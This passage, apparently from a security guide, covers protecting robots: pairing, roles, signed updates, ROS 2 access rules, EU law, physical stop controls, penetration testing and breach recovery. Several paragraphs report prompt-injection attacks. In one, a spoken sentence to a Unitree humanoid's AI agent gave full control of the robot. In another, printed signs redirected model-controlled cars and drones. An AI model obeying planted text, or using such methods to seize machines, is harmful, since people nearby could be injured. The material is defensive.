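Set-up, which engineers call provisioning, should begin with the new owner pressing a button on the robot, because a stranger in the next room can send Bluetooth messages but can't press the button. The robot then accepts pairing for perhaps five minutes. The phone and the robot agree on fresh keys, and both display a short code so that the owner can confirm that no third device has come between them. The robot stores the phone's public key and from then on accepts an owner's commands only if they carry a matching signature.

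In a shop or a hospital lobby, strangers can reach the button too, so it should be behind a locked panel. Once the robot has an owner, adding another should require the existing owner's approval as well as a button press. A set-up code on a sticker is a poor substitute for the button, because a visitor can photograph the code and use it later.

After set-up, the owner should give other people narrower roles.

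| Action | Owner | Operator | Technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a job or drive the robot | Yes | Yes | During a visit, at low speed |
| Watch live video from elsewhere | Yes | Only if the job requires it | No |
| Read fault records | Yes | No | During a visit |
| Install a signed update | Yes | No | During a visit |
| Add or remove people | Yes | No | No |
| Sell or reset the robot | Yes | No | No |

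The table omits stopping the robot because everyone nearby must be able to do it. Spoken commands should carry fewer permissions than an operator has, since a voice is weak evidence of who is speaking.

Role-based permissions usually fail because people share one login. If six café staff use the owner's login on one tablet, the records attribute all their commands to the owner, and a former employee may still know the password. The owner can spot sharing when an account is active during two people's shifts. Manufacturers encourage sharing if adding a second user takes ten minutes or costs extra.

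Technicians' access should expire automatically. A robot company's permanent login to every machine it has sold is close to a shared key. The owner should approve each session on the robot or in the app, and the robot should show when a session is in progress. Some faults need urgent attention at night, so a hospital may want to approve remote repairs in advance for a few hours at a time.

Updates need a digital signature. Unitree only encrypted its update files, which could hide their contents but not prove who wrote them, because anyone with the key could encrypt a file. The maker should keep the private signing key in a hardware security module and put only the public key in its robots. The robot should refuse older versions with known flaws, install updates only while parked, and keep a working copy of the previous software in case the new one fails to start.

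Signatures also stop owners from repairing or improving their own machines. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that owners currently have to hack Unitree's robots to make them secure. Strict signature checks would prevent that. If a maker went out of business, nobody could fix its robots. A reasonable compromise is a switch inside the case that lets the owner add a second signing key. The robot should then erase its stored data, show that it is running unofficial software, and keep its limits on speed and force in a separate controller that software signed with the new key can't change.

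Resale depends on how the cloud decides who owns a robot. Huang and colleagues found that Unitree's cloud gave an unclaimed Go2 to the first account to send its serial number and the expected set-up messages. A stranger could therefore claim a new robot before its buyer did. They could also replay a request to remove an existing owner, claim the robot in the same way, and repeat this each time the owner took it back.

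A clean transfer takes four steps:

1. The seller releases the robot in the app and confirms this on the robot itself.
2. The robot erases its maps, recordings, Wi-Fi passwords and list of users.
3. The cloud ends every open session and removes the robot from the seller's account.
4. The buyer pairs with the robot by pressing the button, and the robot proves its identity to the cloud with its private key.

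Pressing a reset button should not be enough to remove a robot's registered owner, or a thief could sell the robot as easily as its owner. This restriction makes honest sales harder when the owner has died or lost access to the account. In such cases, the maker can accept a receipt, notify the registered owner and wait two weeks before releasing the robot. Buyers should refuse a robot that still shows someone else's name during set-up, and sellers should check after the sale that the robot has disappeared from their app.

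### When the cloud is unreachable

A robot that loses its connection should keep obeying local stop commands and finish or abandon its job safely. A robot vacuum can stop where it is. A hospital robot in front of a fire door should move aside first, using only its own sensors.

A robot that loses its network connection still has to decide whose commands to accept. If it refuses everyone, a broken router can halt a warehouse, but if it accepts whoever was authorised yesterday, an operator dismissed this morning can still drive it. As a compromise, the robot can store signed permissions that expire, for example after 12 hours for operators and a week for the owner. Losing the connection must never give anyone extra permissions, because an attacker can break the connection with a radio jammer or by unplugging a cable. Owners can test this by disconnecting the router during a quiet hour and trying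 commands from each role.

A robot's cloud service can also shut down permanently. In December 2024, the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its $799 companion robot for children, would probably stop working without the company's servers. Embodied later helped owners run a replacement service themselves. A buyer should ask which functions work without the maker's servers and whether the maker has promised to release the software needed to replace them if it closes.

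### Access rules in ROS 2

Many robots run on ROS 2, a free software framework whose programs exchange messages through named channels called topics. For example, a camera program publishes images on one topic, and a navigation program publishes speed commands on another, which the motor controller reads. In the usual configuration, any computer on the same network can read those topics and publish its own speed commands.

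ROS 2 includes tools to restrict which programs can command a robot. The developer gives each program, or group of programs, a certificate and a signed list of the topics it may read and write. Programs check each other's certificates before exchanging messages and can encrypt the traffic. The developer could let a camera program publish images but not speed commands. If an attacker took over that program, the motor controller would ignore any speed commands it sent.

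These rules are off unless a developer turns them on. Developers often don't, and a team about to give a demonstration will usually turn them off. To write the rules, a developer must know every topic that every program uses, and a missing entry can look like an ordinary fault, such as a laser scanner that produces no data for no obvious reason. Each new part needs another certificate and another signed list. Encryption also slows large messages such as video, though the developer can encrypt some topics and leave others readable.

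ROS 2 also has a permissive mode, in which a program without certificates still starts but runs unprotected. In enforcing mode, such a program does not start. Permissive mode helps while a team is introducing the rules but gives a false sense of security if it is left on afterwards. To see which mode is active, a tester can connect an ordinary laptop to the robot's network and list the topics. If any of the robot's topics appear, the rules are not protecting them.

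The Go2 shows what can happen without such rules. It uses DDS, the messaging system beneath most ROS 2 robots. According to NVD (2026), several firmware versions required no authentication or authorisation on one DDS topic, so anyone on the local network could send the robot a program, which the robot then stored.

Turning the rules on would not have stopped every attack described here. The rules control which programs may send commands, but a person usually sends commands through a bridge, a program that passes messages from an app or website to the robot's topics. Because the bridge has permission to send speed commands, anyone who can use the bridge can send them too. In VulnCheck's account of the G1 EDU, the bridge required no login. Someone who already controls the robot's whole computer can also copy the certificates. The rules are still worth setting up on any robot that shares a network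 with other people's devices, starting with the topics that move the robot.

### What European law will require

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make many of these measures compulsory for products with software or a network connection sold in the EU.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The law enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Makers must report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
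| 11 December 2027 | All remaining duties, including those on design and updates |

Since September 2026, a maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These duties also cover robots sold before the law took effect, but they would not have applied to most of the Unitree flaws, because researchers demonstrated those attacks and no criminal is known to have used them.

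The duties that apply from December 2027 go much further. Makers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws, with secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access. Using the same key in every unit would be very hard to defend under that rule. Users must be able to erase their data permanently and reset the product, which helps at resale. Makers must also have a process for receiving reports from researchers, and provide security updates for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years.

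The most serious breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Importers must check that a foreign maker has met its obligations, so a company outside Europe can't avoid the law by selling through a distributor. Enforcement may be weaker than one would expect from the fines, because makers of most ordinary products can assess their own compliance. The law exempts products made exclusively for defence and those already covered by EU medical device rules. It would generally cover a police force's robot dog if the maker also sells it to civilians.

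A robot that reaches the market before 11 December 2027 does not have to meet the design rules unless someone substantially modifies it later. Distributors may discount older stock in the months before that date. A buyer who expects to use a robot for ten years should wait or write the same duties into the contract, including a date until which the maker will supply updates.

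## Bystanders and the physical controls on a robot

Pairing rules and app logins can stop strangers from commanding a robot by radio, but anyone standing beside it can still reach its buttons, ports and battery. Anyone nearby should be able to stop the robot, since a needless stop only wastes a few minutes. Only a few people should be able to start it, because a needless start can crush somebody's hand, and fewer still should be able to reprogram it.

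The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), makes part of this rule law from 20 January 2027. It requires stop controls to take priority over start controls, and it allows a machine to start only when someone deliberately operates a control, unless the machine can start automatically without causing danger.

### Stopping, starting and repairing

An emergency stop is usually a red button on a yellow background that stays down after someone presses it. Under the Machinery Regulation, releasing the button must only permit a restart, so the robot stays still until someone uses the start control. The button should work through its own wiring. If it only sends a message to the robot's main computer, an intruder who controls that computer can make it ignore the message. A stop button in a phone app has the same weakness, so it is useful only as an addition to the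 physical button.

Legged robots are harder to stop safely because a humanoid that loses power falls over. Unitree's G1 weighs about 35 kilograms, heavy enough to injure a child. Under the regulation, an emergency stop must not create additional risks, so a humanoid may need a second or two to crouch before its power goes off. A separate safety controller should run the crouch and then cut the power after a fixed time, whatever the main computer is doing.

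On an industrial robot arm, a mode switch selects automatic running or manual movement. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) of the main industrial robot standard, says the switch should lock in each position, for example with a removable key. Access codes can replace the switch.

When a technician has to work inside the guards while the robot moves, the European Union's regulation requires the selected mode to disable all other modes, reduce the risk, prevent the robot's sensors from triggering dangerous movement, and allow such movement only while the technician holds a control. If a manufacturer can't meet all four conditions, it has to make the work area safe in another way.

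The technician's handheld control is usually an enabling switch with three positions. The robot can move only while the technician holds the switch halfway in. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either.

The enabling switch is normally on the teach pendant, a handheld unit for programming the robot. While a technician is using the pendant beside the arm, nobody should be able to start the arm from elsewhere. The international standard ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025) lists this "single point of control" among its safety functions. If a wireless pendant's battery is flat, its red stop button does nothing, but someone in a panic can't tell. Staff should put dead pendants out of sight, or the maker can design the button to light up only while it works.

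For repairs that need no movement, the technician switches off the power at an isolator, locks it with a personal padlock and keeps the only key. Each additional technician adds a lock, so the power stays off until the last person has finished. The technician then tries to start the robot to check that the power is off. Compressed air, springs and a raised arm can still cause movement, so the technician has to release or support them. A mobile robot carries its own battery, so unplugging the charger doesn't cut its power.

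| Control | Who should hold it | Common bypass | How to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Everyone near the robot | A wire around a button that trips too often, or boxes stacked in front of it | Press every button on a schedule |
| Mode key | The shift supervisor and trained programmers | The key stays in the switch | Mode changes outside planned work |
| Enabling switch | Each person within the robot's reach | Tape or a cable tie holds it halfway | A switch held for an hour without a break |
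| Teach pendant | A programmer who has signed it out | Someone leaves it logged in | Program changes that nobody can explain |
| Isolator padlock | Each technician | A colleague cuts off the lock, or the technician relies on the stop button | Fewer locks than people on the work order |

Most people who bypass these controls are impatient rather than malicious. If an emergency stop trips falsely ten times a shift, somebody will eventually wire around it, so fixing the cause of the false stops works better than posting a warning.

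### Fences, light curtains and slowing near people

A fence around a robot arm has a gate with an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens. If the arm takes a long time to stop, the gate should also stay locked until the arm has stopped. Workers sometimes defeat the interlock with a spare magnet or key that makes the switch register the gate as closed. A supervisor can check for this by opening each gate and confirming that the robot stops.

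A light curtain is a row of light beams that stops the robot when someone breaks one. It has to be far enough away for the robot to stop before the person reaches it:

distance = walking speed × time to detect and stop + allowance for reaching through

Engineers usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second. If the robot needs half a second to stop and the allowance is 13 centimetres, the light curtain has to be at least 93 centimetres away. If somebody raises the robot's speed and it now needs 0.8 seconds to stop, the required distance grows to 1.41 metres, and a curtain placed at 93 centimetres is almost half a metre too close. The speed setting therefore needs as much protection as the curtain.

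Light curtains often switch off briefly to let a pallet through, and a person can tailgate by walking in behind it. The owner can look for times when a curtain switched off with no pallet due.

A robot can also measure the distance to people and slow down as they approach. Suppose an arm moving at 1 metre a second needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 to brake. A person walks 80 centimetres in that time and the arm travels 30, so the arm has to begin its stop when they are 1.1 metres apart. At a quarter of the speed, with the same braking strength, 36 centimetres is enough, plus a margin for measurement error. Some robots work even closer to people and limit the force of any contact.

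Removing the safety fence around a robot also removes a form of access control. The fence keeps everyone without a reason to open the gate away from the pendant, the mode switch and the USB ports. When the robot works in a corridor instead, a scanner that slows it near a visitor prevents an injury but doesn't stop the visitor from plugging a device into it. The owner has to replace both kinds of protection, but sellers of fence-free robots tend to discuss only injury prevention.

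ISO wrote ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, for workplaces that admit only adult workers. It does not address bystanders in public places such as shopping centres, where children may hang on a robot's arm or put their fingers in its joints.

### When strangers interfere

On 8 June 2025, during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, people vandalised and burned at least five robotaxis belonging to the American company Waymo. The cars do not drive into people, so a crowd can hold them in place. Police warned that burning lithium-ion batteries release toxic gases, and Waymo suspended its service downtown. Five cars were about 0.3% of the roughly 1,500 that Waymo said it operated that May.

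In July 2025, a programmer named Riley Walz pranked Waymo by getting 50 people in San Francisco to order its cars to a long dead-end street at the same time. By his account, the cars left after about ten minutes, and Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee and stopped offering rides within two blocks until morning. The prank did no damage, but stronger logins would not have prevented it, because every order came from a real customer.

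Stopping a robotaxi can take even less effort, because the car can't leave with a door open. In February 2026, Waymo confirmed that it was testing a scheme in Atlanta that paid delivery drivers to close doors passengers had left open. Most of those passengers were presumably careless, but someone who left a door open on purpose would also keep the car from leaving.

The strangers in these cases never gained control of a car. They exploited the cars' caution, but a car that pushed its way through a crowd would be far more dangerous. The operator can make up for some of this caution by responding quickly. Several cars standing still on one street should alert staff, who can redirect other cars before they arrive. A limit on orders to one address would also have spoiled the prank, though it would inconvenience people leaving a concert.

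### Ports, batteries and stolen robots

A delivery robot is easier to interfere with than a car because one or two people may be able to lift it. Someone who finds it alone on a pavement at night may also have several minutes to tamper with its exposed parts without taking it away.

| Part | What a stranger could do | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| USB or network port | Load software or copy files | A locked cover, and a port that stays off until the owner approves its use |
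| Service panel | Reach the circuit board or add a part | A lock, and a switch that reports each opening |
| Battery | Steal it, or cut the power to the tracker | A locked latch, and a small backup battery for the tracker |
| Memory card | Copy maps, recordings and Wi-Fi passwords | Encryption, with the key stored in the robot's root of trust |

Ports matter most because someone can use one to replace the robot's software and gain lasting control, as on the Unitree Go2. A locked cover delays this attack only briefly, so the robot should also refuse unsigned software from the port. Technicians need the port for repairs, and one of them will eventually leave the cover off, which a daily inspection should catch.

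Restricting access to a robot's battery can conflict with safety. The Machinery Regulation requires an easily accessible way to disconnect the battery, and firefighters may also need one. A manufacturer can meet this requirement by putting a disconnect switch on the outside of the robot and keeping the battery behind a lock. A thief could use the switch to cut the robot's power, so the tracker needs its own power supply.

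A thief who takes a robot can sell it or its parts, and also has unlimited time to work on its computer. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the Czech university institute CIIRC, considers humanoids more sensitive than industrial robots or surveillance cameras because they combine sensors, network services, remote management and increasingly AI models. A stolen humanoid may contain video of the owner's building, the Wi-Fi password, a working credential for the maker's cloud and perhaps a key that all units share.

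Encryption gives stored data limited protection because most robots unlock their own storage when they start. A thief can switch the robot on and attack it while the data is readable. One remedy is for the robot to require the owner's login before unlocking its storage if it has been out of contact for a day. Someone would then have to visit a robot stranded in a basement over a long weekend, which is an acceptable inconvenience for a machine that roams in public.

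After a theft, the owner should revoke the robot's certificate, change any Wi-Fi password it stored and ask the maker to stop anyone else from registering the robot. Owners often forget to change the Wi-Fi password because they think of the robot as lost property.

### Speech and signs as commands

If a robot obeys spoken instructions, anyone within earshot can try to operate it, and speech from a television could also trigger it. Li and colleagues' survey covers attacks on speech recognition and on speaker verification, which checks who is speaking. It also describes how small changes to a camera's view can make a car misread a stop sign.

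A newer problem is that a robot whose AI model can read may treat the text on a poster as an instruction from its owner. In 2025, Luis Burbano and colleagues found that printed text could redirect cars and drones when placed in view of the models controlling them. The robot's software should label such text as an observation and never as a command, but language models do not reliably distinguish the two.

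In December 2025, Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao of the Chinese security company Darknavy presented *Skynet Starter Kit* at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Hamburg. Qu described how one spoken or typed sentence to the AI agent on a Unitree humanoid led to full control of the robot's computer. By combining this with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, the team could take over any Unitree robot connected to the internet, watch through its camera and use its speaker.

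heise's *39C3*, a German technology site's report on the talk, adds that the G1's handheld radio controller used no encryption and only an extremely weak check on who was sending commands. Unitree said it could fix this only in its next generation of hardware. By the researchers' estimate, the company had already sold more than 50,000 G1s, so a great many robots may keep this flaw for as long as they run.

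The team also made a robot punch a test dummy when it heard a codeword. The robot was running altered motion software, so the demonstration does not show that a stranger could make an ordinary G1 hit someone just by speaking to it. But an attacker with full control of the robot could presumably install similar software.

The agent's privileges made this attack much more serious than a rude answer or a silly dance. An agent that can only choose from a short list of movements can't give someone control of the computer, whatever they say to it.

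### Three remedies for spoken commands

Speaker recognition compares a voice with recordings of authorised people. If it wrongly accepts one stranger in 200, a home robot that meets ten new visitors a month would accept about one every 20 months, while a hospital lobby robot that hears 400 strangers a day would accept about two a day. An attacker can also play a recording or imitate a voice with software, and the system may reject an owner who has a cold. Speaker recognition also doesn't stop a robot from following instructions on a written sign. It is adequate for choosing whose music to play but not for unlocking a door.

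Another remedy is to require approval on a paired device, such as the owner's phone or a nurse's badge, before any risky action. Risky actions might include opening an outside door, handing over medicine and starting a live video call. This works against commands given by voice, recording or sign. It fails if the phone is stolen while unlocked, or if the robot asks so often that people approve without reading. Someone who has fallen may also be unable to reach their phone, so the robot should never need approval to call for help.

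The third remedy is to set fixed limits on speed, force and working area in a controller that the language model can't change. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that text filters don't check whether an action is physically safe, and that an instruction with no harmful words can still cause a dangerous movement. They recommend hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands as the robot acts.

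Such limits can greatly reduce harm. A robot's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so lowering the speed limit from 1.5 to 0.25 metres a second cuts the maximum energy by a factor of 36. But a robot that obeys the limits can still pour boiling water on someone or let a burglar in. And if the main computer can rewrite the limits, they give no protection against an attacker who takes over that computer.

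Fixed limits should come first, since they still work when the other two controls fail. Approval on a paired device should then cover the few actions that are dangerous at any speed. The owner can test both by asking a visitor to give the robot forbidden commands, including some in another language.

### What the standard and the law require

ISO 10218, which covers robots in Part 1 and finished installations in Part 2, first included explicit cybersecurity requirements in its 2025 edition. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), which compares the editions, attributes the change to the danger that someone with unauthorised access could reprogram a robot remotely or switch off its safety functions.

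The standard covers cybersecurity only where it affects safety. That clearly includes a flaw that lets a stranger stop the robot's safety scanner, but probably not one that only leaks video. ANSI's list of uses the standard does not cover includes medical robots, consumer products and service robots that the public can reach. Companies adopt ISO standards voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them.

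The European Union's Machinery Regulation is binding and covers more kinds of robot. From 20 January 2027, manufacturers of new machines have to meet several requirements on unauthorised access:

- Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- The machine must protect its safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate corruption.
- It must record evidence of changes to its software or settings, whether or not someone authorised them.
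- Its control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause danger, where the risks call for this.
- Mobile machines must prevent unauthorised use of their controls where necessary, and remote-controlled ones must respond only to the intended control units.

An autonomous mobile machine must also work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles, or do both if the risks require it. If it has a remote supervisor, that person may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see the machine and its surroundings. These limits would reduce the damage someone could do with a supervisor's stolen login.

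The regulation does not cover motor vehicles, including robotaxis. It also excludes machines designed specially for the police or military, and household appliances covered by certain other EU rules. Most robot vacuums are probably among those appliances. The regulation would normally cover a humanoid robot that greets shoppers, even though ISO 10218 does not.

In January, manufacturers asked for more time in *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), published by the machine-tool association CECIMO. They argued that the cybersecurity requirements were unclear, that the supporting standards would arrive too late, and that the dates should match those of the Cyber Resilience Act. Their concern about the standards is reasonable, since iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists the one on protection against corruption as unpublished. But manufacturers don't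 need a finished standard to know that a robot should reject commands from strangers.

The Commission does not appear to have granted the delay. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an August notice from a French workplace-risk body, still gives 20 January 2027 as the starting date. It also reports that a separate law moves the EU's technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines into the Machinery Regulation, through further rules due by 2 August 2028. Buyers who order a robot with an AI-based safety system before then should ask who will pay for any changes those rules require.

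### Freeing a trapped person

Stopping a robot may not free someone it has trapped. When an arm loses power, its brakes usually lock, so it can keep pressing a person against a wall. Someone then has to release the brakes and push the arm away. ISO 10218-1 has a clause on moving a robot without drive power, and the Machinery Regulation requires instructions for the "immediate and gentle rescue of persons".

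If strangers can release a robot's brakes, a thief could wheel the robot away and a vandal could let a raised arm drop. Requiring a key or login would prevent both, but when someone is trapped, the nearest person with a key may be ten minutes away. A remote supervisor can't always help either, because the trapped person may be blocking the camera or the network may be down.

Anyone should therefore be able to use the release, but it should unlock only the joints and wheels. The cargo box, ports and software should stay locked, and the robot should sound an alarm, notify its operator and stay unable to drive until someone logs in. On a heavy arm, the brakes should lock again as soon as the rescuer lets go of the release, so the arm can't fall far. A picture beside the release should show where to support the arm, since a passer-by won't have read the manual.

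Pranks will be the main drawback of public controls. If each of 200 robots suffers one needless stop or release a week, and each incident takes staff ten minutes, they will spend about 33 hours a week on pranks, or roughly one full-time job. That is a reasonable amount of work for a fleet of that size. An owner who finds it too much can move the robots away from the streets where pranks are most common, but should not put the controls behind a lock.

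A robot with a passenger inside needs different rules. In September 2024, two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo car to pester the woman inside, and the car did not move. She would have been in more danger if the men could have opened the doors. People outside should therefore have to ask the operator to open the doors, while the passenger should always be able to open them by hand from inside. After a crash or fire, the doors should unlock automatically, because the passenger may be unconscious and the operator may not answer in time.

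## Testing the defences and recovering from a breach

To find faults such as a bypassed stop button or a reader that still accepts cancelled badges, the owner has to use the controls as an intruder would. Both devices look normal, and paperwork rarely reveals either fault.

### What undercover testers found

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, sends undercover investigators into government buildings. In 2024 they tried to carry a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife past the guards. GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) reports that the guards detected the item in 14 of 27 tests, and that the guard agency's own covert tests gave similar results.

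Hospitals and clinics for military veterans did worse. GAO's *Facility Security* (2026) reports that investigators carried a knife with an illegally long blade into all 30 sites they tried. Two of the sites had metal detectors, but one was not in use, and when the other sounded, nobody questioned or searched the investigator. At 16 sites, investigators also tried to enter staff offices, storage areas and other non-public rooms, and succeeded at eight. Locked doors stopped them at five.

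A data centre should do much better than this, because it doesn't have to admit the public as a hospital does. But any site can have a detector that nobody switches on or responds to, and it would still appear in an inventory as protection. Kroll's *Data Center Security* (2026) recommends judging security by results such as response and recovery times instead of the number of cameras or badges. Kroll sells security consulting, but GAO's results support the advice.

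Testing also achieves little if nobody acts on the findings. The veterans' department had recorded no decision on more than 80% of the recommendations in its risk assessments. Each failure needs a named person to fix it, a deadline and a repeat test.

### Six tests and their pass marks

An owner can tighten these pass marks for a weight enclave or relax them for a university cluster.

| Test | Pass mark | What a failure points to |
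|---|---|---|
| A hired team tries to reach a chosen rack, by day and by night | Guards stop the team before it touches the rack, every time | The first barrier the team passed without an alarm |
| A stranger tries to follow staff through a controlled door | No entries in 30 attempts | A disabled interlock, or staff who don't like to challenge people |
| An employee reports a badge missing, and a tester tries it at every door | Every door refuses it within five minutes of the report | Door controllers that update only overnight, or a report line that nobody answers |
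| A tester sets off an alarm without warning the guards | Guards arrive before an intruder could finish, in at least 19 of 20 drills | Slow checking of alarms, a long route, or a door the guards can't open |
| Staff start a spare server with a harmless change to its start-up software | The server gets no model key, and an alert reaches staff within five minutes | A careless list of approved software, or alerts that nobody reads |
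| A tester's phone tries to pair with a robot without the owner's approval | Every attempt fails, including after an update | Set-up mode that stays open, a shared key, or a missing ownership check |

Timing of a guard response should start when the sensor triggers, because checking the alarm is often the slowest part. A lost-badge drill should measure how long the employee takes to report the loss, as well as how long the doors take to start rejecting the badge.

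Tailgating tests should include people carrying boxes, since colleagues tend to hold the door for them, and could also include a robot. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a review of humanoid security, describes research in which a Pepper robot tailgated into secure areas and persuaded every participant to plug in an unknown USB device.

Testers need written permission and a contact who will answer the phone at any hour. In September 2019, sheriff's deputies in Iowa arrested two testers from the security company Coalfire inside a county courthouse, even though the state's court administration had hired them. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. Permission to test a robot doesn't extend to its maker's servers, which also serve other customers.

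Hands-on testing of robots is getting easier. In March 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave an AI agent only the product names of several consumer robots, including a lawnmower and a window cleaner. The agent found the robots' network and radio interfaces, looked for weaknesses and built working attacks where it could. People supervised it and stepped in when tests reached the makers' cloud services. An owner without a security team could use such an agent to test a robot before putting it into service, but attackers can use one too.

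Some employees will resent being tricked by their own company. If managers punish the person who held the door, staff will hide the next mistake, so it is better to report results by door or shift than by name.

### What a clean result can show

Suppose a site passes all 30 tailgating attempts. If each attempt really had a 10% chance of success, the chance of seeing no entries would be

(1 − 0.10)³⁰ ≈ 4%

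A clean result is therefore unlikely at a true rate of 10%, but quite possible at 5%. Statisticians summarise this in the rule of three. After a series of independent trials with no successes, the highest true rate that still fits the result, at 95% confidence, is approximately

3 ÷ number of trials

If none of 30 trials ends in a breach, the 95% upper confidence limit on an intruder's chance of success is about 3/30, or 10%. An intruder with a 10% chance per attempt who tried on ten different days would have a 65% chance of getting in at least once. To bring the limit down to 1%, the site would need about 300 trials without a breach.

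The trials also have to be independent. Thirty attempts by the same tester, at one door, on one guard's shift, are weak evidence about the other doors and guards. Similarly, a computer can try to pair with a robot 300 times overnight, but the robot's software will probably respond the same way each time. Varying the software version, the phone and the robot's state is more useful than repeating one attempt.

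If one attempt in 30 succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate rises to about 15%. Fixing the door involved changes the site, so the count should start again from zero, without the other 29 attempts. Even a long series with no successes covers only the methods the testers tried, so a site that stops every tailgater may still have a gap above the ceiling.

### Scoring humanoid robots from documents

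Most buyers can't attack a robot before they order it, so they would welcome a reliable score. Surve and her co-authors developed one called RISK-MAP. They reviewed 89 studies, from which they drew 39 kinds of attack and 35 defences, and scored each robot in four steps:

1. Multiply each attack's likelihood by its impact, both on a scale from 0 to 1, to get its severity.
2. Remove attacks that don't apply to the robot.
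3. Rate how well each defence could stop each attack, and how fully the robot implements that defence. Multiply the two ratings to get the defence's coverage.
4. Combine the defences against each attack, then average the results, giving severe attacks more weight.

The formula for combining defences is

total coverage = 1 − (1 − first coverage) × (1 − second coverage) × …

For example, a defence that could stop 75% of an attack but is only half implemented has a coverage of 37.5%. Two such defences together give about 61%.

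| Robot | Score | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Digit, a warehouse robot from Agility Robotics | 79.5% ± 3.2 | Flaws in what its AI learns to aim for, attacks on software timing |
| G1 EDU, from Unitree | 48.9% ± 4.1 | Unauthorised commands, tampering with running software, attacks on AI models |
| Pepper, a social robot from SoftBank | 39.9% ± 2.8 | Replayed messages, overloading, memory errors |

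Surve and colleagues calculated the margins by repeating the scoring 1,000 times while varying the inputs by up to 25%. They scored all three robots from public datasheets, official documents and an assumed typical installation, and the margins don't account for features on a datasheet that don't work. For example, a separate Bluetooth key for each G1 would count as a good defence on paper, but Unitree's servers decrypted those keys for anyone with an account. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* is based on stronger evidence because its researchers took a G1 apart, examined its files and observed its network traffic.

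The formula also assumes that defences fail independently. If both defences in the example rely on the same secret key, stealing it defeats both, and coverage falls from 61% to zero. Surve and colleagues warn against using the totals to rank very different robots, since a simpler machine may score higher just because it has fewer parts to attack. The score is more useful for finding a robot's weakest area than for choosing between Digit and Pepper.

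*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) has similar difficulties scoring the security of four-legged robots. It gives Boston Dynamics' Spot 8.8 out of 10, the Swiss robot ANYmal 7.2, and Unitree's and Ghost Robotics' machines 2.2 each. ANYmal's score has a low confidence rating because its maker has published few security details and no independent audit is public. The method also subtracts points for known flaws, so a robot that nobody has examined can outscore one that researchers often study. The tie at 2.2 also depends on the weighting. When the survey counts authentication and firmware double, Ghost Robotics falls to 1.4 and Unitree to 2.0.

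### What a certificate attests

A certificate is usually better evidence than a datasheet because an outside auditor has checked something. Buyers need to find out what.

ISO/IEC 27001 covers how an organisation manages information security. A certificate means the auditor found a system for identifying risks, choosing controls and reviewing them. It doesn't mean anybody tried to break in. The organisation also chooses what the certificate covers, which might include the head office but leave out the data hall.

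IEC 62443 is a family of standards for industrial control systems, so it is more relevant to factory robots. Its parts cover, among other things, a maker's development process, single components and complete systems. A certificate for the development process doesn't show that a particular robot is secure, and even a certified robot may still have its default password. The family has its own security levels, numbered 1 to 4 and also abbreviated SL. They are unrelated to RAND's, so a buyer should ask which scale a supplier means by "SL3".

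ANYmal's maker holds certificates for the robot's use in explosive atmospheres, but *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* says these are not evidence that the robot can resist cyberattacks.

Certificates can cover things that a short test would miss, such as whether a maker has an orderly process for fixing reported flaws. A buyer should ask for the certificate's scope, the product version it covers and the date of the last audit, then test whatever it leaves out.

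### Recovering from a stolen administrator credential

Suppose an administrator arrives at work and finds that someone used their login overnight. The company should respond in this order:

1. End the account's open sessions and block new logins with the same command.
2. Revoke the stolen credential, along with any accounts, tokens or security keys the thief created with it.
3. Check what the thief reached, using logs that the account could not alter.
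4. Replace the keys the thief could have read, starting with those that decrypt weights or sign software.
5. Rebuild affected machines from trusted firmware, and check them by attestation before returning them to service.

If staff end the sessions without blocking logins, the thief can sign back in. The team should use clean laptops and a separate phone line or chat service, because the thief may be reading the company's email.

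The investigation may take weeks, so staff should replace the most powerful keys on the first day, even without proof that the thief copied them. But a new key loaded onto an altered server may be stolen as well, so staff should rebuild each affected server before loading its new keys. Before rebuilding, they should copy the drives and memory of a few machines for the investigators.

Rebuilding 2,000 servers takes about 27 hours without a break if each one takes 40 minutes and staff can rebuild 50 at a time. The servers that issue keys should be rebuilt first, because all the others depend on them.

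Investigators sometimes watch an intruder for a few days before acting, since an intruder who loses one account may switch to another that nobody has found. This can be reasonable on an office network, but it is too risky if the account can reach model weights, because the intruder may finish copying them in the meantime.

Recovery most often fails because the team forgot something, such as a backup system with its own list of users. Staff should try the revoked credential on every system, including rarely used ones, and treat the recovery as unfinished if any system accepts it.

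### Recovering a compromised robot fleet

With robots, the first concern is people. Anyone in immediate danger should press the nearest emergency stop without worrying about evidence. For the rest of the fleet, the order is:

1. Bring every robot to a safe stop.
2. Isolate its radios and network connections.
3. Preserve the logs.
4. Reinstall the software from a trusted copy.
5. Pair the robots again with new keys.
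6. Return them to work in stages.

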